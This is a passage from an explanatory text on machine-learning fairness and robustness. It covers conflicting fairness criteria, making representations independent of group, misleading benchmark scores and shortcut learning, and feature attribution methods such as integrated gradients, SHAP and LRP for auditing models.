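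Most of the failures in the first set came from tiny groups. The test set for COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small determined the reported gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 models improved. The remaining model had memorised its training data, which was also used to set the thresholds. Setting them on that data raised the model's gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while setting them on separate data reduced it to 0.007.

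A model can treat groups more equally without making anyone better off. One of Narla's lending models predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Post-processing brought the ratio close to 1, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, which was twice the true rate and up from under 4%. The tool's accuracy target may have caused some of this increase, but Narla did not separate its effect from that of the fairness constraint. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites an earlier study of image models in which fairness methods narrowed gaps by making performance worse for every group.

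### Why the criteria conflict

Developers have to choose a criterion before they choose a method, because the three criteria generally cannot all hold when base rates differ. Write π for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The share of the group that gets a positive decision is:

TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (π_A − π_B). For the bank's odds model, which approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, the difference is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate (TPR = FPR).

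Calibration by group also conflicts with demographic parity. If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score must equal its base rate. The bank's scores would therefore average 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so the two groups could not have the same distribution of scores.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores can satisfy a version of equalised odds for scores only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Parikh and colleagues note that this conflict is weaker for decisions, because suitable thresholds on calibrated scores can sometimes still produce equal error rates across groups.

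### Making activations independent of the group

Adversaries and dependence penalties often have a more ambitious aim than closing one gap. They try to make a network's activations Z independent of the group A, so that nobody could tell the group from them. There are two versions of this aim:

- Full independence: Z has the same distribution in every group.
- Within-class independence: among people with the same true outcome Y, Z has the same distribution in every group.

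Each version guarantees one of the fairness criteria. The head receives only the activations, so let S be the set of activations that lead to a positive decision. Then:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z is in S | A = a)

Under full independence, the right-hand side is the same for every group, which gives demographic parity. The same equation holds among people with a given outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z is in S | A = a, Y = y)

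If activations are independent of group within each class, the share of people in a class whose activations fall in S is the same for every group, which gives equalised odds. Both arguments require that neither the head nor the threshold uses the group directly. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model whose activations reveal the group can still satisfy either criterion if the share of people with activations in S matches across groups, overall for the first criterion and within each class for equalised odds.

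Because full independence implies demographic parity, it has a cost when base rates differ. If e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong decisions in the two groups, then:

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

To see why, suppose the bank approves the same share p of each group. If 50% of group A would repay and the bank approves 40%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, the error rate in each group is at least the gap between p and the group's base rate, which is the share who would repay. The two gaps add up to at least the difference between the base rates, so the two error rates do too.

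For the bank, the two error rates must therefore sum to at least 30%. At p = 40%, the error rates are at least 10% in A and 20% in B. The bank could also approve 50% of both groups, which might leave no errors in A but would make the error rate in B at least 30%.

### What independence cost in experiments

Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and on two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert, detecting edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For their main results, they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census data, this left a training set in which 20% of women and 62% of men had a high-level occupation, the outcome to be predicted.

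The table gives each measure for ordinary training, full independence and within-class independence. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
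| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
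| X-ray, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

On the Dutch data, full independence almost eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalised-odds gap six times as large, lowered AUROC by 0.19 and reduced accuracy from 82% to 64%. Within-class independence kept AUROC at 0.89 and slightly narrowed the equalised-odds gap, but left the parity gap close to its original size.

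Full independence increased the equalised-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets but reduced it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the theory, under which the gap cannot be zero but need not grow. The result also depends on the decision threshold. On Adult with full independence, the gap was 0.40 at the threshold chosen on validation data but only 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, where the model predicted a high income for very few people.

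Activations were never completely independent of the group in these experiments. The results for within-class independence are less certain than they appear in the table. On Adult, the paper's list of individual training runs gives equalised-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for this method, compared with 0.08 in the main results. On the Dutch data, the list gives 0.06 to 0.07 instead of 0.03. On Communities & Crime, which has only 400 test records, the gap varied greatly from run to run.

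Within-class independence also has drawbacks. On the edema task, the calibration gap between men and women grew from 0.01 to 0.07. The method can also hide medically important differences. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, making sick patients' activations similar across groups means that the same activations represent different degrees of severity.

Changing only the scores lowered AUROC less than changing the activations did. When Parikh and colleagues gave men's and women's scores on the Dutch data the same distribution, the demographic parity gap was again about 0.01, but AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. Developers who only want demographic parity therefore have little reason to remove the group from the activations.

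### Which guarantee survives a change in base rates?

Base rates can change after training, for example when doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria that detect more cases in women. Suppose that people with the same group and outcome still look the same to the model, and only the proportions of positive and negative cases change. Within-class independence then survives, because it compares people with the same outcome, and their activations haven't changed. Full independence generally doesn't, because each group's overall distribution is a mixture:

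P(Z | A = a) = π_a × P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) × P(Z | Y = 0, A = a)

A group's approval rate depends on its base rate π_a. The bank's parity model approves 40% of each group, and in B it accepts all repayers and 25% of defaulters. If the base rate in B rose from 20% to 50%, the model would approve 62.5% of B and still 40% of A, and so violate parity. The odds model would still satisfy equalised odds.

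Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With full independence, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-class independence, the equalised-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first, 0.03 at the end), but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

This protection does not extend to changes in what the inputs look like. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for such cases, with 100,000 faces in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The four sets differ in both image style and the correlations between protected attributes and labels, so within-class independence in photographs does not guarantee it in sketches.

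### Why did earlier studies report benefits?

Several earlier studies found that removing group information made models fairer or more accurate. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that if the training and test data come from the same distribution, making a model's representation fully independent of group cannot both remove group information that ordinary training would have encoded and keep everything useful for predicting the label in the test data.

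The proof assumes that ordinary training encodes only information that helps predict the label. Any group information the model encodes must therefore have helped in the training data. It would help equally in test data from the same distribution, so removing it harms prediction.

Jones and colleagues tested an adversarial method in 660 training runs on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. With ordinary random splits, it never clearly improved accuracy for either group. They then biased the training data against one group by dropping some of its examples, corrupting its images or corrupting its labels, and tested on unbiased data. The method helped that group only when they had corrupted the images and the group was easy to identify. When the group was hard to identify, the method lowered accuracy for both groups.

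Another explanation, from Parikh and colleagues, is that the earlier methods probably never removed the information. They trained X-ray networks with adversaries of eight strengths, and probes could still predict a patient's sex from the activations with an AUROC of about 0.95. Even so, the equalised-odds gap for edema was only 0.03. In a separate comparison of 51 configurations, some methods prevented linear probes from predicting the patient's sex, but nonlinear probes still could.

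On this view, the benefits came from weakening the group information rather than eliminating it. The X-ray results at different strengths fit this explanation. For edema, full independence at a medium setting reduced the equalised-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, but the strongest setting raised it to 0.05. The cardiomegaly task showed the same pattern. Parikh and colleagues did not reanalyse the earlier studies, so the explanation is an inference from their own experiments.

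The X-ray networks also show where Jones and colleagues' assumption can fail. After ordinary training, probes could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.98. Enforcing within-class independence reduced this to about 0.6 and lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.01, so most of the information about sex was not needed for the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend reducing group information to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair prediction, instead of removing it all.

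## Why can a good test score mislead?

A score can be measured correctly and still support a false claim. A good score is evidence that a model is robust or fair only if a model without that property would have scored worse on the same test. Many common tests don't meet this condition.

### Tests without a harmful shift

Researchers who compare many models on shifted data often find a pattern called accuracy on the line. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out data like the training data, also have higher accuracy after the shift. Formally, there is a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model:

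|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in distribution) − a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift)| ≤ ε

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If a is positive, models that score better on one measure also score better on the other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues) calls this a useful tool for choosing between models.

The pattern seems to suggest that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a harmful shortcut should raise accuracy in distribution and lower it after the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found similar evidence in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared nine algorithms on DomainBed, a testbed they built from seven datasets that each combine several sources, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*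 (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, offer a different explanation. In most of these benchmarks, the shift doesn't make a model that uses shortcuts less accurate than one that doesn't. Suppose one model sorts birds only by background, and another sorts them only by shape and is 85% accurate everywhere. The background model's accuracy equals the share of birds on their usual background. If that share falls from 95% in training to 90% in the test, the background model is still five points more accurate than the shape model. It becomes less accurate than the shape model only when the share drops below 85%.

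Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts. According to an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak after the shift. Accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets the conditions, so a benchmark that shows the line does not meet them. The group audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world datasets. Most showed the line, and only a few were well specified. The absence of a line is weaker evidence that a benchmark meets the conditions, because random labelling errors in the test set would also destroy the line.

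Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. The model would still score well on new data from a second hospital if that hospital also took most of its X-rays after treatment.

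A correlation that holds in both the training and test data can still be a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that some correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, are so widespread that both datasets contain them. A model that relies on one can score well on average in both and still fail the people who don't fit the pattern.

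### Averages that hide failures

An average score can hide poor accuracy on unusual inputs. In an invented example, model P has an in-distribution accuracy of 90% and model Q 80%. On 100 shifted images, P gets 63 of the 70 ordinary ones right and 9 of the 30 unusual ones, while Q gets 49 and 15. P has the higher overall accuracy, 72% to Q's 64%, despite getting only 30% of the unusual images right, compared with 50% for Q.

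Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such images without group labels. It works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each shifted test example correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size S, search for the examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
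4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Checking every possible subset is infeasible, so the search gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

minimise over s: corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was below −0.3, the threshold for calling it negative.

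| Dataset | Task | Shifted test examples | Largest negative subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
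| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. The positive trend must therefore come from the other 16,433 images. In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. The images outside the subset resembled the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight, while the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

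A search over so many subsets might find a negative correlation by luck, so the controls matter. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. On the most frequently misclassified examples, it was near zero, which suggests that OODSelect was not just collecting hard or mislabelled images. The correlation on the selected subsets was still negative, though weaker, when the search and the final check used different families of network.

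It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had the label "Pleural Other", a category of conditions in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart and got inconsistent answers. OODSelect can therefore find many examples on which better models do worse, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that accuracy on the line can result from aggregation, whereas in the preprint they claim that it often does.

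A score averaged across datasets can mislead in a similar way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ElRep, a method that penalises large activations in a network's final layers. Its worst-group accuracy averages 74.7% over four image datasets, against 61.3% for ordinary training (ERM). But on one of the four, MetaShift, ElRep scores 72.1% and ERM 82.6%. A developer whose data resemble MetaShift would do better with ERM.

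### Replacing one shortcut with another

Training a model not to use a known shortcut can make it rely more on an unknown one. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this with planted shortcuts. In one task, a language model reads two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "sickness" and "illness", and decides whether the second follows from the first. The answer is yes for synonyms and no for antonyms.

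They planted two shortcuts in the training data. The verb was one: "like" went with yes and "love" with no. The other was the opening phrase, which matched across the two sentences when the answer was yes and differed when it was no. They then applied three debiasing methods aimed only at the verb:

- Reweighting gives less weight to training examples whose answer the verb predicts.
- Product of experts trains the model alongside a second one that knows only the verb, so the main model gains little by learning it too.
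- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less sure of its answer on examples that the verb predicts.

The table shows how often each model's answer agreed with each shortcut. A model that ignores a shortcut should agree with it about 50% of the time. The last column gives accuracy on a test set with neither shortcut.

| Training | Agrees with verb | Agrees with opening | Accuracy without shortcuts |
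|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 75.0% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 48.6% | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 49.5% | 100.0% | 70.1% |
| Confidence regularisation | 41.8% | 82.5% | 66.6% |

After reweighting, the model switched from the verb to the opening phrase, probably because using that phrase was now the easiest way to lower the loss. A developer who tested only for reliance on the verb would wrongly conclude that reweighting had worked. Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks in the study, and confidence regularisation did so in three.

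Removing a shortcut also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the task. On a version of a commonsense reasoning task with only one shortcut, reweighting ended the model's reliance on it, but accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.6%, about the same as random guessing. These experiments used BERT, a language model far smaller than today's, with a check on a larger successor. Real datasets may also contain many more than two shortcuts.

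*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found a related effect in newer language models, where reducing one kind of social bias sometimes worsened other kinds and sometimes improved them. This supports the general worry, although the paper measured biased outputs and did not trace them to a second shortcut. A sensible precaution is to measure attributes that the training did not target. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) does this by training three language models to remove gender bias and comparing nine sensitive attributes before and after.

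### Equal scores, different rules

Ravichander and colleagues' results also illustrate underspecification, which means that the training data and the test score are not enough to determine which of several rules a model has learned. The ordinary and reweighted models are almost equally accurate on sentences without shortcuts (67.6% and 67.1%), but the ordinary model mostly follows the verb when it can, while the reweighted one almost always follows the opening phrase.

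More test data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The Waterbirds background rule scores 95% on data like the training set, and so would a model that ignores the background and recognises 95% of birds. With a larger sample, both estimates would be more precise, but the scores would still be equal. They would differ only on a test with a different mix of birds and backgrounds, such as the balanced Waterbirds test set. The rule a network learns may depend on incidental choices, such as its random starting values.

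*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes a method that keeps several versions of a model during adaptation to new data and pushes them to differ. The paper compares ways of doing this on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, and a gradient-based one did best. However, its results for these datasets are average accuracies, which don't show what any version relies on.

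### Group labels in model selection

Some methods need no group labels for training but use them to choose the final model. Suppose a developer has trained two versions of a model, the first with 96% average accuracy and 60% on its worst group, and the second with 93% and 85%. Without group labels, the developer sees only the averages and picks the first. With labels, the developer can pick the second and report a worst-group accuracy 25 points higher. All of that gain comes from the labels, even though neither version used them in training.

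Kumar makes this complaint about JTT. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue more generally that a method without a rule for selecting models is incomplete. Information about the test data can also leak in when developers use that data to select models, or when they start from a network whose earlier training may have covered similar data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn about this risk in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*.

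Choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy, which requires no group labels, tends to favour the models that do worst on the subsets that OODSelect finds. Group labels are therefore often worth using, provided that developers disclose their use and have enough labelled examples. Delzer and Bender's comparison had too few, with only two validation images per rare group.

### Fairness on a different population

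A fairness score also describes one population. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study what happens when the mix of groups changes. If a model approves a share r_A of group A and r_B of group B, and group B makes up a share π of the population, the overall approval rate is:

r_A + π(r_B − r_A)

This rate is the same for every π only if r_A = r_B, which is demographic parity. The invented bank's odds model approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 points. It approves 41% of all applicants when the groups are equally large, but only 34% when 90% of applicants belong to B. Changing only the mix of groups therefore changes the share of applicants the bank approves, but not the parity gap. The same reasoning applies to true positive rates if the mix changes only among people who would repay.

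Taturyan and colleagues trained income predictors on census data from California and applied them to 11 other states. With standard fairness methods, the share of positive predictions fell below its target in states with a high proportion of White residents. Their own method, which also keeps the overall share near a target, stayed closest to it. Even so, the share was not completely constant across states, which they attribute to differences beyond racial mix. On another dataset, their method lost more accuracy than the other methods in reaching demographic parity.

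Changes within groups threaten a fairness claim more directly. For example, the parity gap in Parikh and colleagues' experiment widened once the groups' base rates diverged. A language model's hiring decisions can likewise look fair with a simple prompt but unfair with a more realistic one.

### Why tests are still necessary

A well-designed shifted test measures the outcome people care about, which looking inside a model cannot do alone. For the collapsed-lung model, developers could gather X-rays of patients who have the condition but no chest tube, and count how many cases the model misses. A heatmap that highlights the tube would be a warning, but a hospital couldn't use it to work out how many patients were at risk. Even if the heatmap highlighted the lung instead, the model might still misread the lung.

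Ordinary benchmarks are useful too, because a test that doesn't penalise shortcuts can still show whether a model works with a new camera or another hospital's scanner. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that WILDS revealed large drops in performance on real-world shifts, even for methods that did very well on artificial ones.

Researchers can make the tests stricter. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that can change correlations without anyone editing the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on every new benchmark and reporting accuracy on the large subsets it finds. This can mean training up to 4,200 models, but only once per dataset, and the team has published the subsets for existing benchmarks.

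However, someone has to suspect that the model is using the tube before they can build the chest-tube test. An aggregate score wouldn't raise that suspicion, but a method that traces a prediction back to parts of the image might.

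## How does feature attribution show what a model relies on?

In the collapsed-lung model, high feature attribution scores on the chest tube would point to a shortcut even if nobody had suspected one. To score a feature, a method has to compare the feature's actual value with a point of comparison called the baseline. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation are widely used methods that make different comparisons, so they can give different scores for the same prediction.

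### Integrated gradients

A simple way to score a feature is to take the gradient, the effect of a slight change in that feature on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses an example to show why this can fail. A function's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

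Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output.

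The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), and a feature scores zero if the function doesn't depend on it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the path are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

The user chooses the baseline, which should represent the absence of any signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and, for text, replacing each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros. The choice of baseline can hide a shortcut, such as a model's reliance on a black border around the image. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always gets a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the model relies on it.

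### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's features and called the result SHAP. The baseline is the model's average prediction over a dataset. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction away from that average:

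1. Start with the average prediction, as if all the features were unknown.
2. Reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each feature's changes.

As a formula, with M features and v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i: [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

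The scores sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one. The number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software usually approximates the sum. A common shortcut in the calculation is to treat the features as independent, which means filling in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. For a linear model with weights wⱼ, the result is simple:

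φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two features, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Along the straight path from the baselines to these values, the first feature is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the whole output to it. Shapley values attribute half to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have been changed from their baselines to their actual values. If the features were income (1) and postcode (3), integrated gradients would attribute none of the score to postcode, while Shapley values would attribute half of it to postcode.

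Both methods have been proven to be the only ones that satisfy certain reasonable conditions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These proofs therefore don't show which method suits a particular audit.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it. Each unit j has a relevance Rⱼ, which it divides among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

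Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1 to it. The contributions sum to 3, so the inputs receive relevances of 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2, which still total 6. Because every layer preserves the total, the scores of the pixels sum to the output f(x).

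LRP needs no baseline image. Bach and colleagues measure contributions relative to an output of zero, where the classifier is undecided. They define LRP by conditions, such as preserving the total, that several rules can satisfy. The basic rule above needs a correction when the contributions to a unit sum to zero.

LRP scores also depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. A change in an LRP map after retraining therefore does not prove that the model's decisions depend on different features.

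| Method | What the scores divide up | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | The change in output between a baseline input and the actual one | An input the user chooses, such as a black image |
| SHAP | The difference between this prediction and the average one | The average prediction over a dataset |
| LRP | The output itself | An output of zero |

### Why zero attribution to a group does not show fairness

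Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income to a number that represents their postcode. The applicant's group is also in the data, but the model gives it a weight of zero:

score = income + postcode + 0 × group

Income has the same average in groups A and B, which are equally large. The postcode number averages 0.7 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so its overall average is 0.45. By the linear formula, each applicant's SHAP score for postcode is their postcode number minus 0.45. Averaging the SHAP scores within each group gives:

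| Feature | Average in group A | Average in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The attribution to group is zero for every applicant, yet the mean scores of the two groups differ by 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the attribution to group would miss this gap, but comparing each feature's average attribution in the two groups shows that all of it is attributed to postcode. This decomposition works for any model because each applicant's SHAP values sum to their prediction minus a constant, which cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

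Even the zero for group depends on treating the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee's original definition instead uses the known features to infer likely values for the unknown ones. Learning that an applicant belongs to group A then raises the expected score by 0.25, because it makes a better postcode more likely, but adds nothing once the postcode is known. If income is unrelated to both other features, averaging over the two orders in which group and postcode can be learned gives group a score of 0.125 in A and −0.125 in B. Half of the gap is now attributed to group and half to postcode, although the model is the same. An auditor who reports a zero therefore has to say which version of SHAP produced it.

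Removing a protected attribute can even create this kind of gap. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) consider past interest rates that clerks set using salary and race. A model trained on these rates without race gives weight to postcode instead, in proportion to the correlation between postcode and race. Attribution to race falls to zero, but the model still reproduces part of the discrimination.

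Grabowicz and colleagues also measured feature influence, using SHAP and other measures, in models trained by leading fairness methods. They found that these methods can shift influence onto features associated with the protected attribute, or discriminate in the opposite direction. They propose removing the protected attribute's influence while leaving every other feature's influence unchanged. In the interest-rate example, that would leave a model based only on salary.

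A gap that comes from postcode may still be fair. Grabowicz and colleagues mention graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted less often than men because they applied to departments with lower admission rates. An attribution by group would have traced the gap to the choice of department, yet the process was judged legal. Attribution can trace a gap to a feature, but someone still has to decide whether that feature is a legitimate basis for the decision.

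This decomposition can also reveal opposite gaps that cancel out in the average prediction. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex, then introduces errors into the data. In one simulation, the records understate women's job history, which raises their predicted risk, and omit some of their defaults, which lowers it. The two errors roughly cancel, so the average predictions for men and women show no measurable gap. The average SHAP scores show two opposite gaps, one from job history and one from a shopping score correlated with sex.

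The tutorial then adds sex as a feature. The gap from the shopping score moves to sex, while the gap from job history stays. This suggests that the first gap comes from errors in the default labels and the second from errors in the job history itself. But SHAP cannot always find the cause. If women's reported income is lower, the attribution looks the same whether women earn less or the records are wrong.

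These methods all require running the model on altered or incomplete inputs. For cases where nobody can change the inputs, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring how much information about the protected attribute is present both in a feature and in the final decision. This overlap is only statistical, so it doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

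### Turning a heatmap into a number

A postcode is a single feature, but a chest tube or a lake covers thousands of pixels. People can look at a heatmap and judge whether it highlights the lake, but comparing models requires a number. The simplest is the share of attribution inside a region:

share = (sum of scores inside the region) / (sum of scores in the whole image)

A share of 25% means little if the region also covers 25% of the image, since evenly spread scores would give the same result. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. If half of a watermark scores +3 and the other half −3, the watermark's share is zero, although the model may use both halves.

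In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) correct for the size of the region. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in their main model, and still works if some are missing. They remove one patch at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests a shortcut. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks with the same architecture relied on patches outside the box to substantially different degrees, depending on how they were trained.

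Attention-IoU measures how closely two maps overlap. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, first divide each map by its total, so that its values sum to 1. With m₁ and m₂ for the values of the two maps at the same pixel, the score is:

Attention-IoU = Σ m₁m₂ / Σ [(m₁ + m₂)/2]²

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. For example, if one map puts all its attribution on the first of two pixels and the other splits it evenly between them, the score is 0.5 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.8.

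Serianni and colleagues use the formula to compute two scores. The mask score compares a model's heatmap with the true outline of an object, and the heatmap score compares the heatmaps for two different labels. They make the heatmaps with GradCAM, which combines the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by how strongly the output responds to it.

Serianni and colleagues tested the mask score by training 20 networks on each of several versions of Waterbirds. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. They say the two declines are almost exactly proportional, but in relative terms accuracy fell by 74% and the score by 42%. Although the score falls along with accuracy, a moderate overlap with the right object is weak evidence of robustness, because a network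 that misclassifies most of its worst group still has a score of 0.42 for the bird.

On CelebA, the mask score was not strongly related to worst-group accuracy, but the heatmaps showed details that accuracy did not. To detect lipstick, the network relied on the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Its heatmaps for lipstick and sex matched closely, with a score of 0.94, which suggests that it was using sex as a shortcut.

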